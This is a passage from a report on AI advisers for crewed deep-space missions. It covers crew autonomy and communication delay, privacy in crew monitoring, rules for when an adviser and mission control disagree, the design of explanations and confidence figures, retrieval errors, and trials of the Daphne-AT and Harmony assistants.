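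*High versus low crewmember autonomy during a 105-day Mars simulation mission* (Kanas, Harris and colleagues, 2011) studied six men in isolation and 18 people who monitored them from outside. For ten weeks, mission control planned the work and talked with the crew in real time. For the last five, the crew planned its own work, and messages took as long to arrive as they would from Mars. The crew's mood improved and its overall performance stayed about the same, but the mission control staff became more anxious and less sure of their role. *High versus low crewmember autonomy in space simulation environments* reports much the same pattern from several simulated settings.

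The 105-day study cannot show that autonomy caused the improvement. *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) points out that autonomy and delay began at the same time. They also began near the end of the study, when the men could look forward to getting out.

The test on the space station separated delay from autonomy but was tiny. In *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016), three astronauts and 18 ground staff carried out ten tasks, four of them with a delay of 50 seconds each way, and answered questions after each. The astronauts reported poorer communication on the delayed tasks, along with the stress and lower mood already mentioned. Some of the effect may come from the work itself, because all three scientific experiments fell on days without a delay,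 while spacesuit maintenance fell on a day with one. One astronaut also said, "I didn't participate enough to really bring in useful data."

Evidence from real flights is generally scarce. NASA (2022) notes that researchers have rarely collected data on whole teams in space, and Karasinski and colleagues found only 15 studies relevant to spaceflight that focused on the effects of delay.

Crews also tell the ground less as time passes. In SIRIUS-19, a 120-day simulated Moon mission in the same Moscow facility, six people could telephone mission control without delay only in the first and last ten days. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) reports 320 calls in the first period and 34 in the last. The crew's messages also mentioned fewer problems and requests. Supolkina and colleagues describe this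 as "detachment" from mission control, but they also think the crew had adapted and needed less help. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from Earth because the only visible sign is that the crew is communicating less.

### How an adviser could inherit the tension

None of these studies included an AI adviser, so we can only infer its place in this relationship. As the crew reports less, mission control could start reading the adviser's logs to find out what is going on. If a flight controller then mentioned something that the engineer had told only the adviser, the crew might come to see the adviser as the ground's observer, ask it less and word their questions carefully. The engineer might stop telling it about improvised repairs. If the carbon dioxide alarm then went off, the adviser would have no record of a bypassed valve and could give the wrong recommendation.

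Mission control would have its own reasons to keep reading what the AI passes on. In the 105-day study, its staff grew anxious when the crew took over the planning, and people who are unsure of their role may well ask for more data.

UC Davis models its adviser on mission control's roles. This makes sense technically, but it could make matters worse, because a crew that resents mission control may not welcome an onboard adviser that fills the same roles.

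The opposite could also happen. An adviser that answers immediately might take over the routine exchanges that irritate both sides, and the crew might come to see it as its own equipment. Interviewees told Karasinski and colleagues that delay had reduced micromanagement and brought crews closer together. Researchers could test this by giving similar crews the same adviser, changing only who receives the logs, and counting the questions each crew asks and the faults it leaves out. Because each crew would have only four to six people, the test would require many missions.

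### Monitoring mood, speech and behaviour

The temptation to use an adviser as an observer is greatest where it can monitor the crew themselves. *Off-World Mental Health* (Smith, 2023) lists digital diaries, cognitive tests, cameras that check faces for signs of stress, speech analysis, sleep trackers and badges that record who spends time near whom. The results could go to the person concerned or to someone else, such as the commander.

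NASA has sought tools of this kind through an intermediary, yet2. The request, *NASA Seeking*, requires a system that identifies warning signs of a behavioural emergency. It suggests tiny facial expressions and typing patterns as possible signals, and lists "greater-than-chance prediction" as desirable but not required. A system could therefore meet the requirements without having been shown to predict better than chance, and its warnings would then be a poor basis for reporting someone to their employer.

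Researchers already analyse what crews say to the ground. *The main phenomena of space crews' communication* (Supolkina, Shved and colleagues, 2023) examined cosmonauts' conversations with mission control during several space station expeditions and found that the structure of the conversations changed with workload and stress. In SIRIUS-19, the researchers also used software to classify facial expressions and measure voices in the crew's video messages. They excluded private communication for ethical reasons.

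Of the six people, one showed more fear and sadness over four months, another showed more joy, and three became less expressive. Supolkina and colleagues concluded that the effects of stress on face and voice were mostly individual. An adviser with one general model of a stressed face would therefore misjudge some of the crew. Smith warns that such systems may also misread people from other cultures or take a joke as a sign of happiness.

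The strongest argument for confidentiality is that people hide problems that could keep them from flying. Astronauts told the Institute of Medicine committee for *Safe Passage* (2001) that after seeing a flight surgeon "the best you can do is come out even". Bowers, in *Concerns of Mental Health Amongst the Stars*, adds that astronauts may experience constant monitoring as control rather than care. If they respond by acting cheerful for the camera, the monitoring makes its own data less reliable.

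But relying on what people choose to report can leave problems undetected. Three of the Mars-500 crew reported no symptoms of depression on their questionnaires in any of the 74 weeks. Wrist sensors showed that two of them had drifted into unusual sleep patterns, and for a fifth of the mission they were asleep while the others were awake or the reverse. The questionnaires alone would have missed this problem, which affects who is fit to stand watch.

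The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded that the crew's safety should come before an individual's confidentiality. It compared early deep-space crews to workers in the first nuclear power plants, who should accept more monitoring than workers in the twentieth because nobody yet understands the hazards. The comparison is a good reason to collect the data, but it does not follow that everyone should see them. The committee itself thought that in most cases a plant's employer should not. For a crew, the equivalent would be to keep behavioural data away from anyone who selects astronauts for later missions. (Medical records raise further questions of confidentiality.)

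The space station's code offers a workable threshold. Crew members may not use or disclose one another's personal information without consent, except where immediate safety or the protection of the station requires it. By that test, an adviser could report someone who keeps falling asleep on watch, but not someone who has been short-tempered for a few days. However, this rule binds crew members, not advisers. The code also protects medical data in transmission, but it is unclear whether a mood score worked out from ordinary conversation counts as medical data, so the mission's own rules should cover it.

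The form in which information leaves the habitat matters a good deal. A message that one person wants to talk to a psychologist reveals far less than a recording of an argument, which exposes everyone in the room. The recordings can stay on board and expire after a few days. Each person can see their own scores before anyone else does, and Smith's group is developing a private tool for managing one's own well-being.

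Consent is harder to arrange because the crew cannot avoid a microphone in the only kitchen, even though the station code allows research subjects to withdraw without giving a reason. Sleeping quarters should have no sensors, and sensors in shared rooms need a switch that physically disconnects them.

An AI may also handle messages sent to the crew. Mavrakis and colleagues describe a project that uses AI to filter and adapt messages from astronauts' families to keep them supportive despite the communication delay. A crew should know whenever software has altered a message from home, because someone who finds out by accident may doubt every other message, including those from mission control.

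### When the adviser and the ground give opposite instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One was a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren on their way to Spain. The other was a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots. Both had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. German accident investigators reconstructed the last 50 seconds, given here in local time:

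1. At 23:34:42, TCAS warned both crews of traffic nearby.
2. At 23:34:49, the controller noticed the danger and ordered the Tupolev to descend.
3. At 23:34:56, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down.
4. At 23:35:03, the controller repeated his order. His screen did not show what TCAS had advised.
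5. At 23:35:19, the Boeing's crew reported by radio that they were descending on TCAS advice, but the controller did not take it in.
6. At 23:35:32, the aircraft collided. All 71 people died.

The two aircraft would probably have avoided the collision if both crews had followed the same source of advice, whether that was the controller or TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an addition to it.

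In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against it. Once the pilots report that they are following TCAS, the controller must not try to change their flight path until they report that the conflict is over.

A habitat needs the same kind of rule, agreed in advance and known to both sides. Otherwise one engineer might close off a compartment on the adviser's recommendation while another, following a message from Earth, pumps air through it. Mission control also needs to know what the adviser has recommended. The controller in the Überlingen collision did not know this. That information will arrive late from Mars, so the crew should include the recommendation and their response in their next message.

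However, a crew should not always follow the machine. TCAS handles one narrow problem, engineers have tested it extensively, and the units on two aircraft coordinate their advice. A general AI adviser has none of these advantages. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the instruction to climb and the collision, while a habitat crew often has hours to make the system safe and check the recommendation.

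The delay also makes instructions from the ground less reliable, because they are based on old readings. When Mars is farthest from Earth, those readings are at least 44 minutes old by the time an instruction arrives. Crews in some of NASA's simulations allowed for this informally by ignoring outdated messages from mission control. That is sensible if mission control expects it but otherwise dangerous, especially when an old message contains a warning that still applies.

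A reasonable rule would separate prohibitions from instructions that depend on current readings. A prohibition, such as "do not restart the damaged pump", stands until mission control withdraws it or the commander declares an emergency. An instruction that depends on current readings includes the time they were taken, and the commander may suspend it if the readings have changed. In both cases, the adviser does not settle disagreements between mission control and the commander. If there is no time to consult anyone, the crew follows the emergency procedure it rehearsed.

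### What to settle before departure

The crew and mission control should put these rules in writing and sign them together:

- **Instructions.** One person instructs the adviser from day to day. The rules name their successors in order, and each successor has logged in at least once without help.
- **Updates.** Mission control explains what a new version changes, the commander accepts or refuses it, and the crew keeps the old version so that it can go back. If mission control finds a dangerous fault, it asks the commander to switch off the function concerned.
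- **Logs.** Everyone aboard can read the technical logs, and nobody can erase or edit them. Private questions to the adviser go in a separate log that only the person who asked them can open.
- **What leaves the habitat.** A list names each type of information the adviser sends, how often, and who on Earth reads it. Anything missing from the list stays on board.
- **Mood and behaviour.** Each person knows what the sensors record and sees their own results first. The rules describe the behaviour that triggers an alert to others, and nobody who selects crews receives any of it.
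- **Concerns about the commander.** Alerts go to the commander and one other named person. Those two people may not settle the matter by changing the adviser's instructions.
- **Conflicts.** The rules say which messages from Earth remain binding as they age, and who decides when the adviser disagrees with them.
- **Blackouts.** The crew knows which of mission control's powers pass to the commander when contact stops, and whether the adviser will send the stored logs when it resumes.

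The crew and mission control then need to rehearse with a simulated communication delay. In *Multiteam Systems in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, experts recommended training both to "raise a yellow flag" when they notice a misunderstanding. In one rehearsal, the adviser should recommend one action while the ground orders the opposite. In another, the alert should be about the commander.

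## Presenting a recommendation: explanations, confidence and when to speak up

Good advice can still do harm if the crew misreads it or if it arrives while an engineer is in the middle of a repair. Whoever sets up an adviser has to choose whether it waits for a question or interrupts, whether it offers one action or several, how it states confidence, how much reasoning it shows and which sources it cites. The choices that work best for planning may work poorly during an alarm.

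### Waiting or interrupting

NealAI replied only when Kim typed a question. Such an assistant never interrupts anyone, but a crew cannot ask about a fault nobody has noticed. CNES, the French space agency, is developing an assistant called AMAIA that would also raise problems unprompted. *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (Baron, Marche and colleagues, 2025) gives rising carbon dioxide and a low sensor battery as examples.

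The battery can go on a list that the crew reads each morning, but rising carbon dioxide should reach whoever is on watch. A reasonable rule is that the adviser interrupts only if waiting for the next pause in the work would leave the crew with fewer options. In an emergency, an interruption can save a life, but it can also make an engineer lose their place in a valve sequence. On a quiet day, a needless alert does little harm, but a crew that gets ten of them may start dismissing all alerts unread.

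This rule rests on reasoning, because few experiments address the question. Selva et al. (2022), in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, planned to test what happens when Daphne-AT, the fault-diagnosis system, takes the initiative. The experiments the group published in 2025 and 2026 tested explanations. HOME STRI's *Human-Autonomy Teaming in the Aerospace Research Simulator* describes research in a simulator at the University of Colorado Boulder into ways to measure an operator's mental state so that the system can adapt to it. An adviser could use such a measurement to hold back minor messages from a busy person, but it should never hold back an urgent warning.

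Speed matters too. AMAIA sends common requests, such as a question about the carbon dioxide level, to a simple program that usually responds in under 0.2 seconds, and sends only harder questions to a language model. NealAI's model took 4.5 seconds on average to respond, which is fine for planning. In an emergency, the crew should get plain readings from an ordinary display.

### One action or several

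A crew under time pressure usually needs one recommended action, since comparing several takes attention they may not have. With more time, several options are better, especially when the choice depends on what people value. A food rationing plan, for example, should come with alternatives, each showing who would go short and for how long.

A single recommendation hides what else the crew could do. The adviser can address this by naming the main alternative and giving the reason for rejecting it. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* calls this a contrastive explanation, one that covers why an agent made one decision over another. The crew must also remain free to do something that is not on the screen, which is the principle behind NASA's rule on manual control.

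When the diagnosis is in doubt, the best recommendation may be a check. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta et al., 2022) describes a planned version of Daphne-AT that would do this when the readings fit both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor. It would ask the user to look at the filter, and would then update its diagnosis. This check takes a few minutes, breaks nothing, and shows the crew which repair to attempt.

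### Stating confidence

A confidence figure is useful only if it matches the adviser's record. About 80 in 100 of the diagnoses an adviser gives at 80 percent confidence should be correct. Testers can check this before launch by running the adviser on faults whose causes they already know. But a language model can write "94 percent" just because it is a plausible figure, and the crew can't tell from the screen whether a figure was produced this way.

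Words are quicker to read than numbers, but one person may take "likely" to mean 55 percent and another 90. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, compared two versions of Daphne in simulated spacecraft faults. Each participant had one session with likelihoods in words and another with numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. Participants performed worse when the diagnosis was highly uncertain, and the second version was particularly effective at improving their performance in those cases. Because that version added both numbers and justifications, the experiment cannot show which helped.

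*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (2022)*, an earlier experiment with 286 people, compared several kinds of explanation with a baseline that had none. It found that counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, were helpful, and that confidence scores alone had shortcomings. That makes sense for a crew, because an engineer who is told "a clean filter would point to the sensor" can check the filter, while "70 percent" gives them nothing to check.

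In an emergency, a rounded confidence figure beside the recommended action is enough. When there is time, the adviser can list the possible causes of the problem, with a likelihood and a reason for each.

### How much reasoning to show

An explanation can improve one thing and leave another unchanged or worse. For that reason, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, compared explanation types in a spaceflight simulator on five separate outcomes:

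- **Performance** is how well people do the task, such as how many faults they diagnose correctly.
- **Workload** is the mental effort it takes.
- **Situation awareness** is how well they grasp what is happening around them, including whether the backup is still running.
- **Trust** is the attitude they report towards the system.
- **Preference** is which version they would rather use.

The group behind Daphne has run a series of experiments on the first four. In an early one, reported in *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022), participants faced simulated faults in two sessions. They received a diagnosis and a recommendation in both sessions, but an explanation in only one.

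In the later version of this design, Dutta, Josan and colleagues also varied how often the AI was right (*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, 2025). Each of the 30 participants had an adviser of high, medium or low accuracy, and again completed one session with explanations and one without.

| Outcome | Better with explanations? | Affected by the adviser's accuracy? |
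|---|---|---|
| Performance | Yes | Yes |
| Workload | No improvement listed | Yes |
| Situation awareness | Yes | No significant effect |
| Stated trust | Yes | No significant effect |
| Confidence in one's own answer | Yes | Yes |
| Preference | Not measured | Not measured |

The row on trust shows that explanations made people trust the adviser more, while its accuracy made no detectable difference. This is worrying because calibrated trust should depend on accuracy.

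Accuracy may well have affected trust without the experiment detecting it, because the sample was small. If each accuracy group had ten people, a comparison of two groups would miss a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large, about half the time. The comparison of explanations is stronger because each person tried both versions.

Larger experiments in medicine point to the same danger. In *Fool Me Once? (2024)*, 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI that gave a written explanation, highlighted parts of the image, did both, or gave no explanation. Written explanations alone led participants to rely too much on the AI. Written explanations combined with highlighting were the most useful, but an explanation full of errors did harm even when the AI's answer was correct.

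HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes how researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia in 2026 compared several ways to explain AI diagnoses of skin conditions, including similar images, heat maps and text from a language model. According to Digital Health Insights, the text strongly influenced people without medical training even when it was wrong. Astronauts are highly trained, but a pilot who has to repair the air system because the engineer is ill may be closer to these lay people than to doctors.

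*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers 20 papers on explanations with an average sample of 285. Explanations raised trust and reliance in several of these papers, but in others they added to mental load, slowed people's work or left trust unchanged. Another review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, found that teams often prefer an AI that does not explain itself continuously. Explanations worked better when a specific condition triggered them, such as low confidence or a risky action.

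In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, less experienced controllers were more willing to adopt a system that used heat maps as explanations, while some experienced controllers preferred one without explanations.

The best explanation for a crew is therefore a short one that they can test. A fluent paragraph may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, but anyone can compare a reading with the gauge or look at a filter. In an emergency, the screen should show one such reason, with the rest a tap away. When people have time, they can read everything before deciding. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance (2024)*, participants played a commander in Mars orbit who received the AI's verdict on a probe's landing, with its reasons, and then decided without a time limit whether to go ahead.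 Findings from untimed tasks like this apply better to planning next week's spacewalk than to responding to an alarm.

### How an adviser retrieves a procedure

A language model that answers from memory can mix up two procedures or invent a third. To reduce this risk, developers connect the model to a library of approved documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. AMAIA's version works roughly as follows:

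1. Engineers split the manuals and procedures into short passages. Software turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A crew member asks a question, and the software turns that into a vector too.
3. The software finds the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, (q · p) / (|q| |p|), where q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The closer the result is to 1, the better the match.
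4. The software gives the best passages to the language model along with the question.
5. The model writes an answer from them.

In *Toward an Earth-Independent System for EVA Mission Planning*, Li and Whittle (2025) give an example from a spacewalk. An astronaut reports high carbon dioxide and asks for the next step. The software fetches the procedure for a scrubber malfunction, or the rule on ending a spacewalk, and the model answers from that text.

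The adviser should cite the document, step and revision so that someone can open the page. "According to standard procedures" is too vague to look up. In an emergency nobody will read the whole procedure, but a crew member can still quickly check that the cited step is for the right machine.

### Which errors retrieval does not prevent

Similarity between texts is a poor guide to whether a procedure applies. Instructions for the old filter and the new one use nearly the same words, so their vectors will be close together, and the software may fetch the wrong instructions.

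Tests of NealAI, which sorted questions into classes instead of comparing vectors, show how often a system can consult the wrong source. Knestel and colleagues tested it with simulated copies of the robots in four situations, such as one in which a robot had lost track of its position. They asked 110 questions about the screen, the protocol, steering and general matters, twice for every robot in every situation. They discarded the few results in which NealAI wrongly blocked a question as off-topic. In the remaining 3,431, NealAI chose the right class 84 percent of the time. It put most of the other questions in the "general" class, for which it fetched no specific text.

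Questions about particular robot actions were harder. NealAI recognised 74 percent of them as such and matched 78 percent of those to the correct action, so both steps succeeded only about 58 percent of the time (0.74 × 0.78).

Part of the cause was that the developers, to help the model sort questions, had also given it a description of the selected robot and a list of what that robot could currently do. When Knestel and colleagues removed this information, accuracy rose from 71 to 90 percent on steering questions and from 74 to 92 percent on questions about the screen, but fell from 74 to 48 percent on questions about robot actions. The list had made the model more likely to classify any question as one about robot actions. Giving an adviser more context can improve its accuracy on some types of question and reduce it on others, and only testing each type separately will reveal this.

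NealAI sometimes answered correctly even when it used the wrong source. The team's expert judged about 86 percent of its final answers correct when it had used the right source and 43 percent when it had not. For robot actions, 79 percent were correct despite a wrong source, because the model still had the list of available actions when it wrote its answer. It had no similar fallback for questions about the screen, so a wrong source there nearly always led to a wrong answer, including the one it made up for Kim about the overlays. If NealAI had displayed the source it was using, Kim might have noticed the mistake.

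Even with the right source, about one answer in seven was wrong. NealAI uses a small model, Mistral Small 3.2, but some kinds of error would remain even with a much better one. Retrieval cannot correct a faulty sensor, so if the sensor indicates a fault that does not exist, the adviser will fetch the procedure for that fault. Retrieval also cannot account for a valve that the crew bypassed last month unless someone recorded the change.

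Li and Whittle argue that retrieval alone fails on problems that need exact mathematics or physical simulation, such as predicting how much oxygen an astronaut will use on a steep route. They propose that the language model call dedicated software for these calculations.

### Splitting the adviser into specialists

The UC Davis design for spacewalks, modelled on mission control, has separate agents for functions such as planning, monitoring equipment and tracking the astronaut's body. (An agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps.)

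Li and Whittle describe an early version called RASAGE, which assigns each stage of the work to a different agent. A planning agent identifies the information needed to answer the question. A retrieval agent fetches the procedures and runs the physical models. A third agent compares the results with the safety limits and requests more information if something is missing. A fourth writes the recommendation, with reasons and sources.

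This lets the crew see which stage produced a figure, and lets engineers test or replace one agent without touching the rest. But all four agents in RASAGE use the same small language model, so a misunderstanding in that model could affect every stage. Agreement between the first and last agents is therefore not an independent check.

UC Davis tested its design on a reconstruction of Apollo 14, whose astronauts became disoriented on the Moon in 1971 and turned back about 40 metres from the rim of a crater they were trying to reach. The system reproduced key functions of mission control and could trace its output to source documents. These results are encouraging, although the developers already knew what had happened on the mission.

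The group also built EVA-Bench, a set of more than 600 tasks based on NASA spacewalks, to test language models. The models did well at finding procedures but much worse at planning several steps ahead and handling the unexpected. This fits Li and Whittle's own assessment of mission control's jobs, in which they rated tracking procedures as highly suitable for automation but troubleshooting as only moderately so. Unfortunately, a crew needs an adviser most when no procedure fits, since it can look up a procedure without help if it has to.

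### A recommendation for a failed scrubber

Suppose the main carbon dioxide scrubber shuts down in a habitat with four people and 100 cubic metres of air. The backup starts. All the details here are invented, but a poor adviser might display this:

> The carbon dioxide scrubber has failed. Its inlet filter is clogged (94% confidence). High carbon dioxide can cause headaches, confusion and loss of consciousness. I recommend restarting the air system and replacing the filter immediately, following standard procedures.

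The message sounds competent, and it could turn a minor fault into an emergency. It leaves out the backup, which would also stop if the whole air system were restarted. The medical warning is true but adds only alarm. The message also leaves out the possibility that the filter might be fine.

The left column below, read from top to bottom, is a better version.

| What the crew sees | Why it is there |
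|---|---|
| The main scrubber shut down at 14:05. The backup is running. Carbon dioxide is steady at 0.3 percent. | The crew first needs to know whether they are in danger. |
| If the backup also stops, carbon dioxide will reach the 0.8 percent limit in about five hours. | This tells them how long they have to think. |
| **Leave the backup running and look at the main unit's inlet filter.** | It is one action, and it does no harm if the diagnosis is wrong. |
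| Do not restart the air system. This would stop the backup. | A tired person might try a restart first. |
| Probable cause: clogged filter, about 70 percent. Faulty airflow sensor, about 25 percent. Airflow readings fit both. | The crew can see the main alternative and why the readings cannot settle it. The figures have to come from tests on known faults. |
| If the filter is clogged, ask the commander to approve a replacement. If it is clean, test the sensor. | The check can prove the adviser wrong, and the decision on repairs stays with the commander. |
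| Source: air system manual, procedure 4.2, steps 1 to 3, revision of 3 March. Readings from 14:12. | Anyone can open the page, and can see whether the readings are out of date. |
| No record of the last filter change. | Someone aboard may remember it, and that could change the diagnosis. |
| Earliest reply from mission control if you write by 14:15: 14:59. | The backup gives them time to ask. |

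The five hours is a rough estimate. Four people breathe out about 0.1 cubic metres of carbon dioxide an hour, which raises the level in 100 cubic metres of air by 0.1 percentage points an hour, so the remaining rise of 0.5 points takes about five hours.

With two people in a sealed rover of 10 cubic metres and no working scrubber, the level would climb five times as fast and reach the limit in about an hour. The driver would then need a much shorter message that gives the time left, the one action to take and anything not to touch. A button can bring up the likelihoods and the manual reference once someone has a hand free.

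## Building and measuring trust before and during the mission

A clear recommendation helps only if the crew knows how much to trust it. Crew members have to learn this before they depend on the adviser, by working with it on faults with known causes. They also need a way to check whether their trust matches the adviser's reliability.

Daphne-AT is one of the few AI advisers that have gone through both a laboratory trial and long simulated missions. A group at Texas A&M University, led by the aerospace engineer Daniel Selva, built it to help crews with life-support faults. Students in the laboratory did much better with it than without it, but trained crews in a sealed habitat showed no clear benefit.

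### How Daphne-AT diagnoses a fault

Daphne-AT combines live readings with a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores things together with the links between them. As Selva et al. described it in 2021, the graph has several hundred entries and links, mostly taken from the test habitat's own procedures. It covers the parts of the life-support system, the faults each part can develop and the procedures for fixing them. A diagnosis takes four steps:

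1. The software reads the levels of oxygen, carbon dioxide and trace contaminants, and checks whether each is within its normal range.
2. If a value leaves its range, the software alerts the crew.
3. It compares the abnormal readings with the "signatures" of known faults. High carbon dioxide, low oxygen and high humidity together, for example, can mean that the carbon dioxide scrubber has failed.
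4. It follows the links from the suspected fault to the matching procedure and shows the crew both.

In the TWiT podcast episode *More AI in Space* (2025), Selva said that this narrow store of facts helps prevent made-up answers. However, it also means the software cannot recognise a fault whose signature nobody entered. Dutta et al. acknowledge that the first version lacked a planned feature for taking in the crew's own observations.

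### Results in the laboratory and the habitat

After a pilot with five people, the group ran its first full laboratory trial with 12, whose average age was about 25. Each had one session with Daphne-AT and one without, and faced five faults per session in a virtual model of the habitat. Josan, Dutta and colleagues, in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, give these averages:

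| Outcome | With Daphne-AT | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Faults solved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 45.5 | 66.0 |
| Situation awareness score | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The first two differences are statistically significant (p = 0.002 for each). The third fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, and Texas A&M Engineering, the college's news service, later reported no significant change in situation awareness. Participants also solved the faults faster with Daphne-AT.

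The habitat trials took place in HERA (Human Exploration Research Analog), a sealed habitat at the Johnson Space Center where four people live for 45 days at a time. The participants were professionals, including engineers, pilots and nurses. Each participant first worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The crew then worked together on six harder faults, again using Daphne-AT for half of them.

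In early 2022, when Selva et al. had data from the laboratory and a single HERA crew, they wrote that all results so far showed significant improvements. After more crews had taken part, Texas A&M Engineering reported that Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how long people took to resolve faults.

Published accounts differ on how many people took part. Texas A&M Engineering mentions eight crews of four, or 32 people, while a conference abstract on trust mentions 16 people over four missions. Selva told TWiT that the group ran two studies in HERA. Most likely, the abstract covers the first study, with four crews, and the larger number covers both. The trust scores would then come from 16 people and the result about time from as many as 32.

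### Why did the benefit shrink?

Daphne-AT probably helped the HERA crews less than it helped the students in the laboratory, but it may still have helped them somewhat. In the laboratory, the improvement in faults solved was a little larger than one standard deviation of the differences between a person's two sessions. Even a sample of 16 people would almost certainly have been enough to detect a time saving on that scale in HERA, but it could easily have missed a saving half as large.

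Selva's explanation to Texas A&M Engineering was that the HERA participants had more training and experience. They had weeks to learn how the adviser and the equipment worked, and the researchers had a limited number of faults to show them. This is plausible, because someone who has already fixed the same scrubber twice needs little help diagnosing it. If it is right, HERA crews should have been faster than the students without help, and Daphne-AT should have helped them most in their early sessions. The times for each session would show whether that happened.

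Selva now favours a rival explanation. Without Daphne-AT, the students had to search a manual of about ten pages, while the HERA crews had a one-page emergency chart. The chart, modelled on those used on the space station, lists the signature of each fault next to its procedure, so it contains much of the information in Daphne-AT's knowledge graph. Selva told TWiT that such a chart is probably good enough for simple or recurring faults, and perhaps quicker than Daphne-AT.

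The adviser had also changed. Dutta et al. report that speech recognition got much worse in HERA, probably because of echo, and that the software needed a special dictionary to tell "two" from "to" and "too". The crews also needed to talk to the adviser while their hands were full. The group eventually dropped the natural-language interface for that series of missions, so the crews could not question Daphne-AT in their own words.

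The two settings differ in too many ways for the results to show that training and experience account for the gap. In a simple follow-up experiment, researchers could give half of a group of students the manual and the other half the chart, then test everyone with and without Daphne-AT. If the adviser hardly helped the students who had the chart, the chart would explain most of the gap. Selva's original explanation would look much stronger if the adviser helped both groups equally.

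Even before anyone runs the experiment, whoever equips a station should write the best one-page chart they can and compare the adviser with that, since a comparison with a thick manual makes the software look better. A chart costs almost nothing and still works when the computers are down. Selva expects an adviser to be most useful for complex or unknown faults, which a chart may not cover, but that is still a hypothesis.

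### What the trust scores can support

Both groups also filled in Jian's trust survey, a common questionnaire in which people rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Five of the statements express distrust, such as being wary of the system, and seven express trust, such as being confident in it. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, gives the average scores:

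| Setting | People | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, working alone | 12 | 30.67 | 2.83 |
| HERA, working alone | 16 | 25.95 | 3.03 |
| HERA, working in groups of four | 16 | 30.60 | 3.14 |

The standard error indicates how far such an average would typically vary from one sample to the next.

It is unclear whether 30 is a high score, because Josan does not give the range and researchers add up this survey in more than one way. If they count all 12 statements, with the distrust items reversed, scores run from 12 to 84 and 30 means considerable distrust. If they count only the seven trust items, scores run from 7 to 49 and 30 is slightly above the middle. More than 70 percent of the laboratory participants considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy, which fits the second method better. It is safest to compare the three scores only with one another.

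Even that comparison is weak evidence. People working alone scored 4.7 points lower in HERA than in the laboratory, but the standard error of this difference is √(2.83² + 3.03²), or about 4.1, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 13 points lower in HERA to 4 points higher. Selva told TWiT that he saw no significant difference in trust between the two groups as a whole.

In HERA, people scored 4.7 points higher in groups than alone. Because the same 16 people gave both scores, this difference would reach the usual threshold for significance only if their two scores correlated at about 0.75 or more. Even a real increase might not be due to being in a group, because the group sessions came second. By then everyone had used Daphne-AT for longer, and Selva said that trust tended to grow quickly with use.

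Individuals differed much more than these averages did. A standard error of 3.03 among 16 people implies a standard deviation of about 12 points. Selva recalled that a couple of commercial pilots were more reluctant than others to rely on the AI, and that at least one of them was also the commander. This is anecdotal, but a commander's attitude affects the whole crew if the commander must approve the adviser's recommendations.

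The biggest limitation of these trials is that nobody could find out whether participants would have noticed a mistake by Daphne-AT. Selva said that the system almost always gave the right answer, so participants were correct to trust it more as time went on.

### What changed under isolation

Hilgers and colleagues tested the assistant Harmony with the same seven crew members before and during a two-week mission at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah. The crew, aged 21 to 31, tried it a week before departure and then on days 4, 8 and 12 of their stay. The researchers gave them situations to ask about, such as a teammate's dislocated shoulder, pancakes made from dried ingredients or a broken water supply, and Harmony answered aloud. For the last session, the crew were outdoors in heavy suits and very tired.

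The developers first planned to run a model on a local computer, but they switched to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, because its answers were faster and more relevant. The system was therefore not strictly an embedded adviser during the mission.

The crew rated Harmony on a scale from −3 to +3, and every average stayed above 0.8, the threshold for a positive rating. Over the four sessions, they found it more attractive and stimulating to use, but they rated it lower for usefulness, dependability and the trustworthiness of its content.

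This is easy to miss because the study also has a scale called "Trust", which ended higher. That scale measures whether people feel their data are safe, not whether the answers are right.

Harmony's answers about purifying water did worst, averaging 1.86 out of 5 for quality. Only 29 percent satisfied the person on the first attempt. Yet the crew's average confidence in these answers was 69 percent, slightly above the 66 percent for all questions. Relying on these answers could have harmed a crew that really needed the water.

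Isolation may not have caused any of these changes. The questions, the surroundings and the crew's fatigue also changed, and the novelty wore off. A second group using Harmony at home on the same days would have helped separate these possible causes.

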